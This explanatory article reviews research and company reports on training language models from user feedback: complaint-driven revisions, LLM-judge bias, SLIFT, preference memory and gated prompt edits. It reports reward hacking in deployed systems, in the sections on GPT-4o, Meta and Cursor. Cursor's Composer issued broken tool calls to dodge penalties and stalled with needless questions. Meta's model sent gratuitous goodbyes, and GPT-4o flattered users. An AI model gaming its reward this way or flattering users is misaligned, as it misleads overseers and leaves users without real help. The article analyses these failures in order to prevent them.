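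The researchers also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise each criticized answer with and without the complaint. They then used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether each revision addressed the complaint.

| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
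| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

The paper also gives a second pair of figures for the small model on planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is similar.

Vague complaints also helped the models fix errors. In a smaller test on planted errors, a complaint that named the problem without giving the solution raised the large model's fix rate by about 6 percentage points and the small model's by 17. Saying only that the answer was wrong raised the large model's rate by about 3 points and the small model's by about 10. So a bare thumbs-down on the flour recipe could still be useful if the developer asks a model to look for the mistake.

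The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions without seeing the complaint. On the real data, it preferred the large model's revision made without feedback in 55% of cases and the one made with feedback in 33%. For the small model, the figures were 52% and 35%.

Both revisions may have fixed the problem, so these preferences aren't necessarily mistakes. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision in 34% of the large model's 215 cases and 54% of the small model's 274.

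### Why the judge overlooks the fix

When the judge compared the faulty answers with the originals, which differed only in the planted errors, it chose the original at least 96% of the time for every type of error. But two revisions differ in many other ways. A model that doesn't know what is wrong with an answer can still improve its tone and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such changes made up a larger share of the edits in revisions made without feedback. They concluded that the judge favours style over corrections to the content.

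A judge may also lack the same knowledge that the model it judges lacks. Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions in cases where only the revision with feedback had worked. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback to fix the error itself. Qwen3-8B chose correctly between its own revisions 67.6% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 80.8% of the time.

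A stronger judge can therefore help a developer train a small model, but a company training its most capable model may not have one.

Improving the style first didn't solve the problem. The researchers took the revisions the large model had made without feedback and revised them again with feedback. They compared the results with answers revised twice without feedback. In 123 cases, only the version with feedback fixed the problem, but the judge chose it just 34.2% of the time.

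### What remains in dispute

The planted errors are stronger evidence that complaints are informative, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. With real complaints, they tested whether each revision did what the user had asked, but only one of the revisions came from a model that had the user's feedback. That revision had an advantage even if the user was mistaken. For example, if a user wrongly insists that a recipe needs 500 grams of flour, a revision that changes the correct amount to 500 counts as a fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe the measure as an approximation for real data.

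Human annotators also agreed with the automatic check much less on real complaints, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 for 63 real cases compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The rate of agreement behind a kappa of 0.24 depends on how common each verdict was. If the annotators and the check each marked 80% of cases as fixed, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on about 76%.

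Some of the real cases where only one revision supposedly worked were therefore probably misclassified, so the judge may have done better than 34% and 54%. On planted errors, where the check was more reliable, the judge chose the correct revision in 54.6% of the large model's cases and 80.9% of the small model's. The evidence for a blind spot is strong, but its size on real complaints is uncertain.

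Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the feedback, although they expect their findings to hold in training. Liu and colleagues saw an improvement on MTBench but not on WildBench. Biased judging could help explain the WildBench result, although an LLM judge scores the answers on both benchmarks. Another possible explanation is that a complaint helps a model fix one answer without teaching it much about other requests, so feedback could be informative in a conversation and still be a poor training signal.

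### Gates that depend on an LLM judge

Suppose a developer uses each complaint to revise an answer, but keeps the revision for training only if an LLM judge prefers it to one written without the complaint. In the 215 real cases where the large model needed feedback to fix the problem, this filter would discard about 142 of the revisions, or two thirds, even though they contain something the model couldn't work out for itself. If the developer instead trained on whichever revision the judge preferred, the model would learn from an answer that still has the fault whenever the judge chose the one written without the complaint.

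The developer could show the judge the complaint, which made a large difference to the reward model used by Liu and colleagues. This would direct the judge to the problem the user raised, but it might also lead the judge to approve a revision that follows a false complaint. The judge may lack the facts to check the complaint, so checking it still requires a source outside the conversation. A veto meant to stop manipulation has the same limitation.

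### Complaints that apply to one person

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also estimated how many real complaints are useful only to the person who made them, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether addressing each real complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The model accepted complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing essentials, but rejected those about taste or personal circumstances. It accepted 47.9% of the complaints.

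A human reviewer checked 165 of these decisions and judged 86% correct and 7% incorrect. The reviewer didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

The researchers applied this filter before they measured the fix rates, so the two results can be combined. Of every 100 complaints, about 48 would apply to everyone. In 21.5% of those, the large model fixed the problem only when it had the feedback, which leaves about ten of the original 100. For the small model, about 13 remain. These estimates depend on the unreliable check for real complaints, but they suggest that a developer needs a lot of feedback to get a few new lessons that apply to everyone.

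### Using the whole message

The simplest way to train on a user's reply is to reduce it to a label. OpenClaw-RL, a system for training AI agents, takes a majority vote on whether each response was good, bad or neutral. Voting reduces random mistakes. If each vote is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of three votes will be right about 90% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a mistake that the votes share, which is also true of a vote among reward models. A single label also can't show that a user wanted one part of an answer corrected and another part left alone.

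Hindsight distillation uses the words of the user's reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and others adapted the method to user conversations in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). It compares the same model's predictions with and without the reply. Training moves the predictions made without the reply towards those made with it, so that the model learns to answer as if it already knew what the user would say.

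As Li and colleagues describe it, the version for stored conversations minimises

$$L = \text{average over positions of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{without reply}} \,\|\, P_{\text{with reply}}\big),$$

where each $P$ gives the probabilities of the next word at one position in the original answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second, and it is zero when they are the same.

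Feedback is weighted by how much it changes the model's predictions. If a user replies "thanks" and the predictions hardly change, the update is small. If the user says "it should be 1,500 grams", the probability of that number may rise sharply, which makes the update larger. But a request for the amount in cups could change the predictions just as much, and so could a false correction that the model accepts. The size of the change doesn't indicate whether the lesson is true or applies to other people.

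### Sorting the parts of a message

One message can contain several lessons. For example, a user might reply to the bread recipe with "It should be 1,500 grams. Could you use cups, and also write me a shopping list?" Li and colleagues developed SLIFT, a method that splits such a message into separate points and treats each one differently.

SLIFT sorts each point $c$ by comparing it with the original request $x$. Let $V(x)$ be the set of all fully valid answers to the request, and let $V(x;c)$ be the answers in that set that also satisfy the point. For a point that describes the requested answer, the rule is

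$$\text{role}(c) = \begin{cases} \text{Fix} & \text{if } V(x;c) = V(x), \\ \text{Spec} & \text{if } V(x;c) \text{ contains some but not all of } V(x), \\ \text{Null} & \text{if } V(x;c) \text{ is empty.}\end{cases}$$

A Fix is a requirement that every valid answer has to meet, such as giving 1,500 grams when the recipe needs that amount. A Spec is an optional refinement, such as using cups when an answer in grams would also be valid. A Null is a point with no lesson for the original request. Unclear remarks and new requests, such as the one for a shopping list, also count as Null.

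Nobody can list every valid answer, so the model being trained applies the rule using written instructions. Its input contains only the original request and the point to classify. The instructions include a warning that a user's later wish doesn't prove that the original request required it. If the model can't classify a point reliably, it labels the point Null.

Requirements change the model's default behaviour. SLIFT leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called the Generalist, with a modified version of hindsight distillation:

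$$L_G = \text{average over positions of } \Big[D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,B)\Big].$$

$G$ contains the Generalist's next-word probabilities without any feedback. $H$ contains the original model's probabilities when it is given the requirements, and $B$ contains its probabilities when it isn't. The first term trains the Generalist to follow the requirements without being given them. The second keeps the Generalist close to its earlier behaviour, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5.

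Suppose the next word can only be "1,500" or "500". The original model gives "1,500" a probability of 10%, which rises to 90% when its input includes the correction. The loss is lowest when $G$ is proportional to $H^{2/3}B^{1/3}$, which gives "1,500" a probability of about 68%. Without the second term, the loss would be lowest at 90%.

Optional refinements train a separate set of weights, called the Specialist. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then chooses either to keep the answer or to apply a change, which it describes in a short instruction. Its loss is

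$$L_S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log P_S(z_i \mid x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the request, $y_i$ is the Generalist's answer, $z_i$ is the correct decision with any instruction, and $N$ is the total number of words or word pieces in those decisions.

The original model writes the correct decisions for training. It has access to the refinements the user asked for, but it may call for a change only if something in the request or the answer suggests that the change is relevant. If a user wants cups but nothing in the request suggests it, the model calls for no change. In one of the paper's examples, a person wanted an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard, and the Specialist suggested a shorter opening and bullet points so that a busy manager could read it quickly. SLIFT can learn a refinement that suits a type of request, but it doesn't store each user's preferences.

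### What sorting the feedback achieved

Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 real exchanges derived from WildChat. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points in this feedback as requirements, 43% as optional refinements and 38% as having no lesson.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to open-ended requests, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the one in the log. The DPO and imitation methods learned from answers that the model had rewritten in response to the feedback.

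| Method | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro | Preferred to logged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on feedback | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Imitating rewritten answers | 81.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 76.9 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 | 77.1 |
| Hindsight distillation | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 | 75.7 |
| SLIFT, requirements only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 77.5 |
| SLIFT, complete | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 | 78.8 |

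All three methods that used unsorted feedback made the model slightly worse on every test. SLIFT improved three of the scores and hardly changed the fourth. The second model, Ministral3-14B, showed the same pattern. These results support the finding by Liu and colleagues that real feedback can harm a model. But they also suggest that a developer can avoid the harm by choosing what to learn from each message.

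Sorting may not explain the whole difference. The Generalist's loss included a term that kept it close to its earlier behaviour, which the hindsight distillation used for comparison lacked. The Generalist's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times as high as in hindsight distillation. DPO and the imitation method used a rate 25 times as high as SLIFT's, which could have damaged those models. Li and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how well hindsight distillation works with its developers' own data and settings.

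They also removed parts of SLIFT to see which ones mattered. The next table shows the results for Ministral3-14B. MemoryBench measures how well a model learns from simulated feedback on its own answers. The other two columns show results for models trained on the real exchanges.

| Version of SLIFT | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Messages not split into points | 51.3 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
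| Points sorted without the original request | 50.7 | 67.3 | 64.0 |
| Requirements and refinements both train the Generalist | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Refinements discarded | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist never taught to keep an answer | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

The largest loss came from training the Specialist only on examples where it should make a change. The IFEval score fell by 12 points, to well below the 65.9 the model scored before any training on feedback. The Specialist probably changed answers that already followed the instructions. Training the default model on optional refinements gave about the same results as discarding them, so they were useful only when the system could decide case by case whether to apply them.

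In the complete version, the Generalist also rewrites an answer whenever the Specialist flags it for revision. These rewrites were rare. On IFEval, they changed 71 of 541 answers, and the score rose by 2.4 points, or about 13 answers.

Li and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, to check the sorting. Of the points in the real data that SLIFT had classified as requirements, Qwen3.7-Max classified 84% the same way and 13% as optional or having no lesson, and left the rest undecided. Some personal preferences are therefore probably still entering the default behaviour. No people took part in this check, so mistakes that both models make could have gone unnoticed.

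SLIFT also has no independent test of whether a correction is true. A model that knows only the shop's old returns limit can classify the new 14-day period as a requirement only if it takes the user's word that every valid answer would say 14. It will learn false corrections if it usually trusts users about such changes, and miss new facts if it doesn't. The experiments didn't include deliberately false corrections, so they don't show which mistake is more common.

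### Storing personal feedback separately

A developer can save a user's preferences without changing the model that everyone shares. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) store each preference as a note, such as "when solving algebra, show each step". The system retrieves notes that seem relevant to a new request and adds them to the model's instructions. A mistaken note can affect only one user's answers.

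The system still has to learn which notes to retrieve. It assigns each user a list of numbers, called a vector, and prioritizes notes that match it. The system updates the vector based on the user's next message, counting words such as "incorrect" or "redo" as a negative reward and words such as "thanks" as a positive one.

A complaint may have nothing to do with the notes. If the model gets the amount of flour wrong, the system shouldn't learn to ignore the user's preference for cups. Hao and colleagues therefore multiply each update by a number $g$, which estimates how far the choice of notes was responsible:

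$$\text{change in user vector} \propto g\,(r - b)\,(v_{\text{used}} - v_{\text{expected}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ is the user's recent average reward, $v_{\text{used}}$ is the average vector of the notes the system used, and $v_{\text{expected}}$ is the average vector its current settings predict.

After a strongly negative reply, $g$ is 0.9 if none of the retrieved notes resembled the request, because the system probably retrieved the wrong ones. If at least one note was clearly relevant, $g$ is 0.2, because the fault was more likely in the answer. The same complaint has 4.5 times the effect in the first case. The researchers report that without this gate, the user vectors grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

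The system was tested on maths and programming tasks with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions. Its main benefit was less work for the user rather than better answers. It completed 55.2% of the tasks, compared with 54.3% for a model with no memory. It ran out of turns in 26.4% of sessions, compared with 28.8% for a system that wrote itself a summary after each session. Users had to write about 7% less than with the summaries.

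A system that retrieved notes without a user vector ran out of turns in 44.3% of sessions. Hao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the vectors, but the long-term vectors averaged only 0.0033 in length at the end. Unless the system scales them up considerably, vectors this short can reorder only notes with almost equal scores, so it is hard to see how they could have prevented so many failures. The simulated users may also have repeated their preferences more consistently than real people would.

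### Waiting for more evidence

Developers can also put a general lesson in the prompt, the instructions that a model receives with each request. A prompt is easier to inspect and restore than a model's weights, but a bad edit affects every later answer until someone reverses it. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) tested when a system should edit its prompt if some of the feedback is false.

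The gates borrow from proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard way to regulate machines such as heaters and motors. The proportional gate edits the prompt after every reported error. The integral gate keeps a running total,

$$A_t = 0.9\,A_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest feedback reports an error and 0 if it doesn't. The system edits the prompt when $A_t$ reaches 1.5, then resets the total to zero. One error isn't enough, but a second error within six steps is, because the first still contributes at least 0.53. The derivative gate uses the same total, but also restores the old prompt if errors become more frequent after an edit.

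In one test, a model had to learn whether odd or even numbers were red, and the colours swapped three times over 120 steps. In another, it had to find a hidden number between 1 and 100 that sometimes changed. Xu corrupted 10% of the feedback. The table shows averages over five runs with Qwen3-14B. In the hidden-number test, $e_t$ could exceed 1 when a guess was far off.

| When the system edits the prompt | Colours: accuracy | Colours: edits attempted | Hidden number: average error | Hidden number: edits attempted |
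|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.8% | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| After every error | 90.2% | 20 | 4.7 | 64 |
| After accumulated errors | 89.7% | 10 | 4.4 | 39 |
| After accumulated errors, with restoration | 83.3% | 7 | 10.7 | 19 |

Waiting for more evidence roughly halved the number of edits to the colour rule without clearly changing accuracy, since the differences between those two gates were smaller than the variation between runs. The gate that could restore the old prompt did worse. It compares only five observations before an edit with five after, so one additional error is enough to undo the edit. It also can't edit again until it has those five later observations, even if the task has changed.

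The integral gate still acts on many false reports. If the prompt is correct and 10% of the feedback is false, there is a 47% chance that a false error report will be followed by another within six steps. Raising the gate's threshold would prevent more of these edits but would delay its response to a real change. When the colours swap, about 90% of reports are errors, so the gate usually responds after two steps.

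Accumulating evidence could help a system learn from the 50 ratings that favour the shop's new returns policy, which a filter on implausible labels would drop. The integral gate doesn't judge plausibility, so repeated reports of the same error would lead to an edit. But Xu tested the gate with random errors and a single source of feedback. An attacker could submit the same false complaint until the total reached the threshold, and many honest users could repeat the same misconception. A developer who used such a gate for a chatbot would need to keep a separate total for each subject, limit how much any one account could add, and check the claim against the shop's current policy before changing the prompt.

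## What companies report from deployed systems

Xu's gates respond when users report an error, but users of a released product may reward the error instead, as they did with a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions in the model's prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

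The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the problem. It believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

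Testing each change separately can miss a combined effect. In a hypothetical example, the main reward scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1.2 points. The honest answer leads by 1.8 points with any one change and by 0.6 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI could have measured how much the ratings contributed by training the same update without them, but its account includes no such comparison.

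OpenAI's fixed tests of the update generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The A/B test also favoured the update. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to produce.

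Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked the model, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

### Why removing false ratings would not have helped

Suppose 1,000 people each compare an honest review of their business plan with a flattering one. Of these, 950 choose sincerely, and 70% of them prefer the flattery. The other 50 click at random.

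| | Prefer flattery | Prefer honesty | Share for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 690 | 310 | 69% |
| Sincere ratings only | 665 | 285 | 70% |

The bias comes from the sincere ratings, as it did with the simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Perfectly filtering out careless ratings would therefore make the bias slightly stronger, and correcting for random flips or trusting careful users more would have a similar effect.

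A filter could have helped if people had manipulated the ratings, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they did. Giving the ratings less weight or penalizing sycophancy separately would have addressed the problem more directly.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its fixed tests and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. Apart from the promises about communication, these changes all concern how OpenAI tests models and decides whether to release them, and none changes how thumbs ratings enter training.

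OpenAI also pays people to judge conversations they took no part in. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which summarises an investigation by 404 Media, contractors on Project Lily read anonymised ChatGPT conversations and assess whether the answers address the question. They also look for sycophancy and a patronising tone. A reviewer has less reason than the user to enjoy the flattery. But the reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes, and one said the guidelines change constantly and often contradict themselves. Their judgements can therefore be noisy too, and reading private conversations raises privacy concerns that counting thumbs-ups does not.

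### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta varied the weight of user approval in a live experiment, which gives better evidence about cause. Han and colleagues first had to choose which reaction to use. They examined whether new users of Meta's assistant were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose heart share was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of staying. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-ups and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-downs. Hearts had the strongest positive link, and the researchers also considered them easy to interpret.

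They trained the heart model on a million examples. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled responses with hearts to make up 10% of the data. On 5,000 later conversations, the model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen response with a heart above one without 85% of the time. In a separate check on public data, training on single labelled responses instead of pairs reduced accuracy by only about 3%.

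Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the rewards determined which one was used for training. The researchers made three versions that differed only in the weight given to the hearts reward, assigned users to them at random and collected at least a million prompts for each. The table combines results from the live test with scores on fixed prompts.

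| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the higher weight has a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight has an interval of just under 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues calculated both intervals as if every prompt were independent. One person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, and the smaller increase may not be distinguishable from zero.

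Their introduction describes the gain in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both scores got worse. The 16% fall in helpfulness at the higher weight is hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero, so the difference in points is more informative. At that weight, the version trained without hearts leads by 0.25 points, which means it would win a typical comparison about 56% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. At the lower weight, it leads by 0.07 points and would win about 52% of the time.

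The main change users would notice was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. A developer who used its score as a measure of general satisfaction would actually be training for warmth.

At the higher weight, the model sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. The researchers saw no such repetition at the lower weight and listed that version as free of visible reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the reward without serving its purpose. But that version still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the model trained without the heart reward, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

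Part of the cause may be that each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not lower the score of a needless goodbye on the prompts used for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation. They left this for future work and relied on trying several weights instead.

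The link between hearts and retention also gives little reason to expect that more hearts would keep more users. The higher weight raised the share of responses with a heart from about 0.10% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the reported relationship implies that this rise would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. More likely, people who already like the assistant both leave hearts and come back.

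### Cursor's training on programmers' behaviour

Cursor makes a code editor, and it trains its models on what programmers do with the output. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

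$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model does better by showing nothing when a suggestion has less than a 25% chance of being accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and usage stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit was fewer interruptions.

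Composer, a larger Cursor model, reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from use of the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it automatically for regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good.

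The speed keeps the training data close to the model being trained. If Cursor trained on reactions to a much older version, it could keep reinforcing a behaviour that no longer helped. Real use also avoids the errors of a simulated environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is simulated and use tricks to get a better reward.

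In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or confidence intervals. If the changes are relative and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, about 82% would stay afterward.

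The survival rate can also rise while the model does less useful work. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 60 are easy and 40 are hard. Edits survive on 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, so 74 of 100 edits survive. If the model stops attempting half of the hard tasks, 64 of 80 edits survive. The rate rises from 74% to 80%, but programmers keep ten fewer edits.

A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, so it helps to report the amount of accepted text as well. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for its Copilot assistant and 20% more accepted and retained characters. The character count would normally fall if the model had only made fewer suggestions. Both figures are GitHub's own measurements.

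### When a model learns to exploit the gate

Cursor's Composer model learned to avoid hard tasks. To read a file or run a command, the model issues a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid, so those examples could never receive a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

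The discarded calls can become more common even though training never reinforces them. In an invented example, the model makes a normal attempt at a hard task 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. The normal attempts usually fail, so training makes them less likely, but it doesn't reduce the broken calls because they are discarded. If each round halves the odds of a normal attempt relative to a broken call, the odds fall from 19:1 to about 0.6:1 after five rounds, and the model makes a broken call 63% of the time.

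Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. The size of the penalty matters, but Jackson and colleagues do not give it. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds on 20% of hard tasks. A normal attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so a penalty of −0.5 would still make a broken call the better option. A penalty of −1 would remove that advantage on every task.

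Any rule that discards examples can create this incentive if the model's behaviour can trigger the rule. For example, if a developer excludes every conversation that fails a safety check, a model about to receive a bad rating can prevent the rating from counting by giving an answer that fails the check. Removing a user's accidental clicks is safer because the model has little control over which clicks are accidental.

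Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it also learned to avoid bad rewards by putting off risky edits and asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

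Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk or the new formula, but Jain's simplified reward shows how a developer could limit unnecessary questions. An edit with a chance $p$ of acceptance is worth $p - 0.25$. If a question is worth 0, asking is better than editing when $p$ is below 25%. A penalty of 0.1 per question lowers that threshold to 15%. A fixed penalty would also discourage necessary questions, so the developer would need to check whether the answers improved the edits that followed.

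Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked too few questions, whereas Composer asked too many. Users tend to give hearts to responses that close a conversation, while Composer's questions let it put off edits that might have been penalized. Whether feedback leads a model to ask too many questions or too few therefore depends on how the reward treats a response that doesn't finish the task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice it and each attempt becomes a bug report. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which leaves the programmer without the code. It is less convincing for flattery, since a flattered user may have no complaint. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of Cursor's examples it did not.

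A fast cycle can replace a bad version quickly, but it leaves people little time for careful testing. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. In that time, a five-hour cycle could produce nine new versions. A developer working at this speed would need automatic tests for gradual changes, such as a falling edit rate, and would have to compare each version with a much older one as well as the previous one.

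Feedback can also improve a product without becoming a reward. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, found that its agent lacked efficient tools for looking up definitions and references in code. The company added them to the product and the training environment, then retrained the model. Penalising the agent's failures could have taught it to work around the missing tools, but only an engineer could add them.

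### What a company's own account can establish

Meta's test had a proper comparison group, so the heart reward very probably caused the extra hearts. The test doesn't show that users were better off, because it measured the same reaction that the reward predicted. Cursor's A/B test can show that one version did better than another on the measures Cursor chose, but isolating how much of the improvement came from user feedback would require comparison with a version trained the same way without that feedback.

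OpenAI's account has the weakest evidence about cause, because several changes arrived together and the company explained them afterwards. It is still strong evidence that good fixed tests and a favourable A/B test can miss a serious problem, since one case is enough to show this. The broken tool calls likewise show that a model can learn to exploit a filter. Neither case shows how often such failures happen. Companies choose what to publish and can describe only the problems they found, so a product with no reported failures may have had none or may have been poorly monitored.

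None of the three companies reports a live test of the same model trained with and without a filter on individual ratings. Meta tried filtering out data that penalised refusals, but measured the effect on the reward model, not on users. BlenderBot 3's developers compared filtered with unfiltered reactions, but on a much smaller system and with crowdworkers' judgements as the standard. Showing that a filter protects a large commercial chatbot would require a similar comparison that measures an outcome other than the approval used in training.

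### How feedback controls shape the data

Developers can train only on the reactions their products record. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to study how products ask for feedback. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight gave users no way to comment on those features. They also asked 24 eBay employees to evaluate existing feedback forms and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

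The products almost always collected negative feedback but collected positive feedback less often or in less detail. Some collected both on the web but only complaints on phones. A developer who compared web and phone users could wrongly conclude that phone users were less satisfied, because phone users had no way to give positive feedback.

Users also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when a feature produced a single item, some thought the thumbs referred to that item and others to the whole feature. Interpretations varied more when the feature produced a mixture of text and product listings. If an assistant gives a correct bread recipe with a bad picture, a thumbs-down meant for the picture could become a negative label for the recipe. Filtering the ratings can't recover what the user meant unless the product records which part they were judging.

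The most serious complaints may never reach the training data. Participants in a study by Frik and colleagues readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful answers, but some who had to report something harmful looked for a separate reporting link or customer support. A reward model trained only on thumbs ratings would learn more about mild irritation than about serious harm. Frik and colleagues recommend offering both routes, but the developer would still have to combine the reports with the ratings before training.

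A list of reasons could help a gate separate factual errors from matters of taste, but only if users understand the choices. The eBay employees found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart. Users tended to take "unsafe" to mean physical danger and to overlook online threats such as harassment. Many also assumed they could choose only one reason, so an answer that was both false and offensive might be recorded as only one or the other.

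Frik and colleagues recommend that the form offer six to eight reasons, a clear option to choose several, and an open text box. They would merge some categories that people often chose together, for example into "Offensive or biased". Merging them makes the form easier to use, but the developer can no longer tell from the category alone which of the two problems a user meant.

The researchers would also keep every detail optional, since a user who thinks an explanation is compulsory may leave without voting. They would let people withdraw feedback for a few seconds after sending it, a simple way to remove mistaken clicks that only the user can identify. Some participants valued this for ratings sent in anger, although many didn't notice the link in the prototype until the researchers pointed it out.

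The researchers tested how 13 users understood the forms, using imagined problems with shopping features. They didn't measure how well a model learned from the feedback or how often people would use the controls in a live product. eBay employs two of the four authors, funded the other two's work and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, but the two outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests. A developer could test the recommendations by randomly assigning users to different forms and having independent reviewers check a sample of the ratings from each form.
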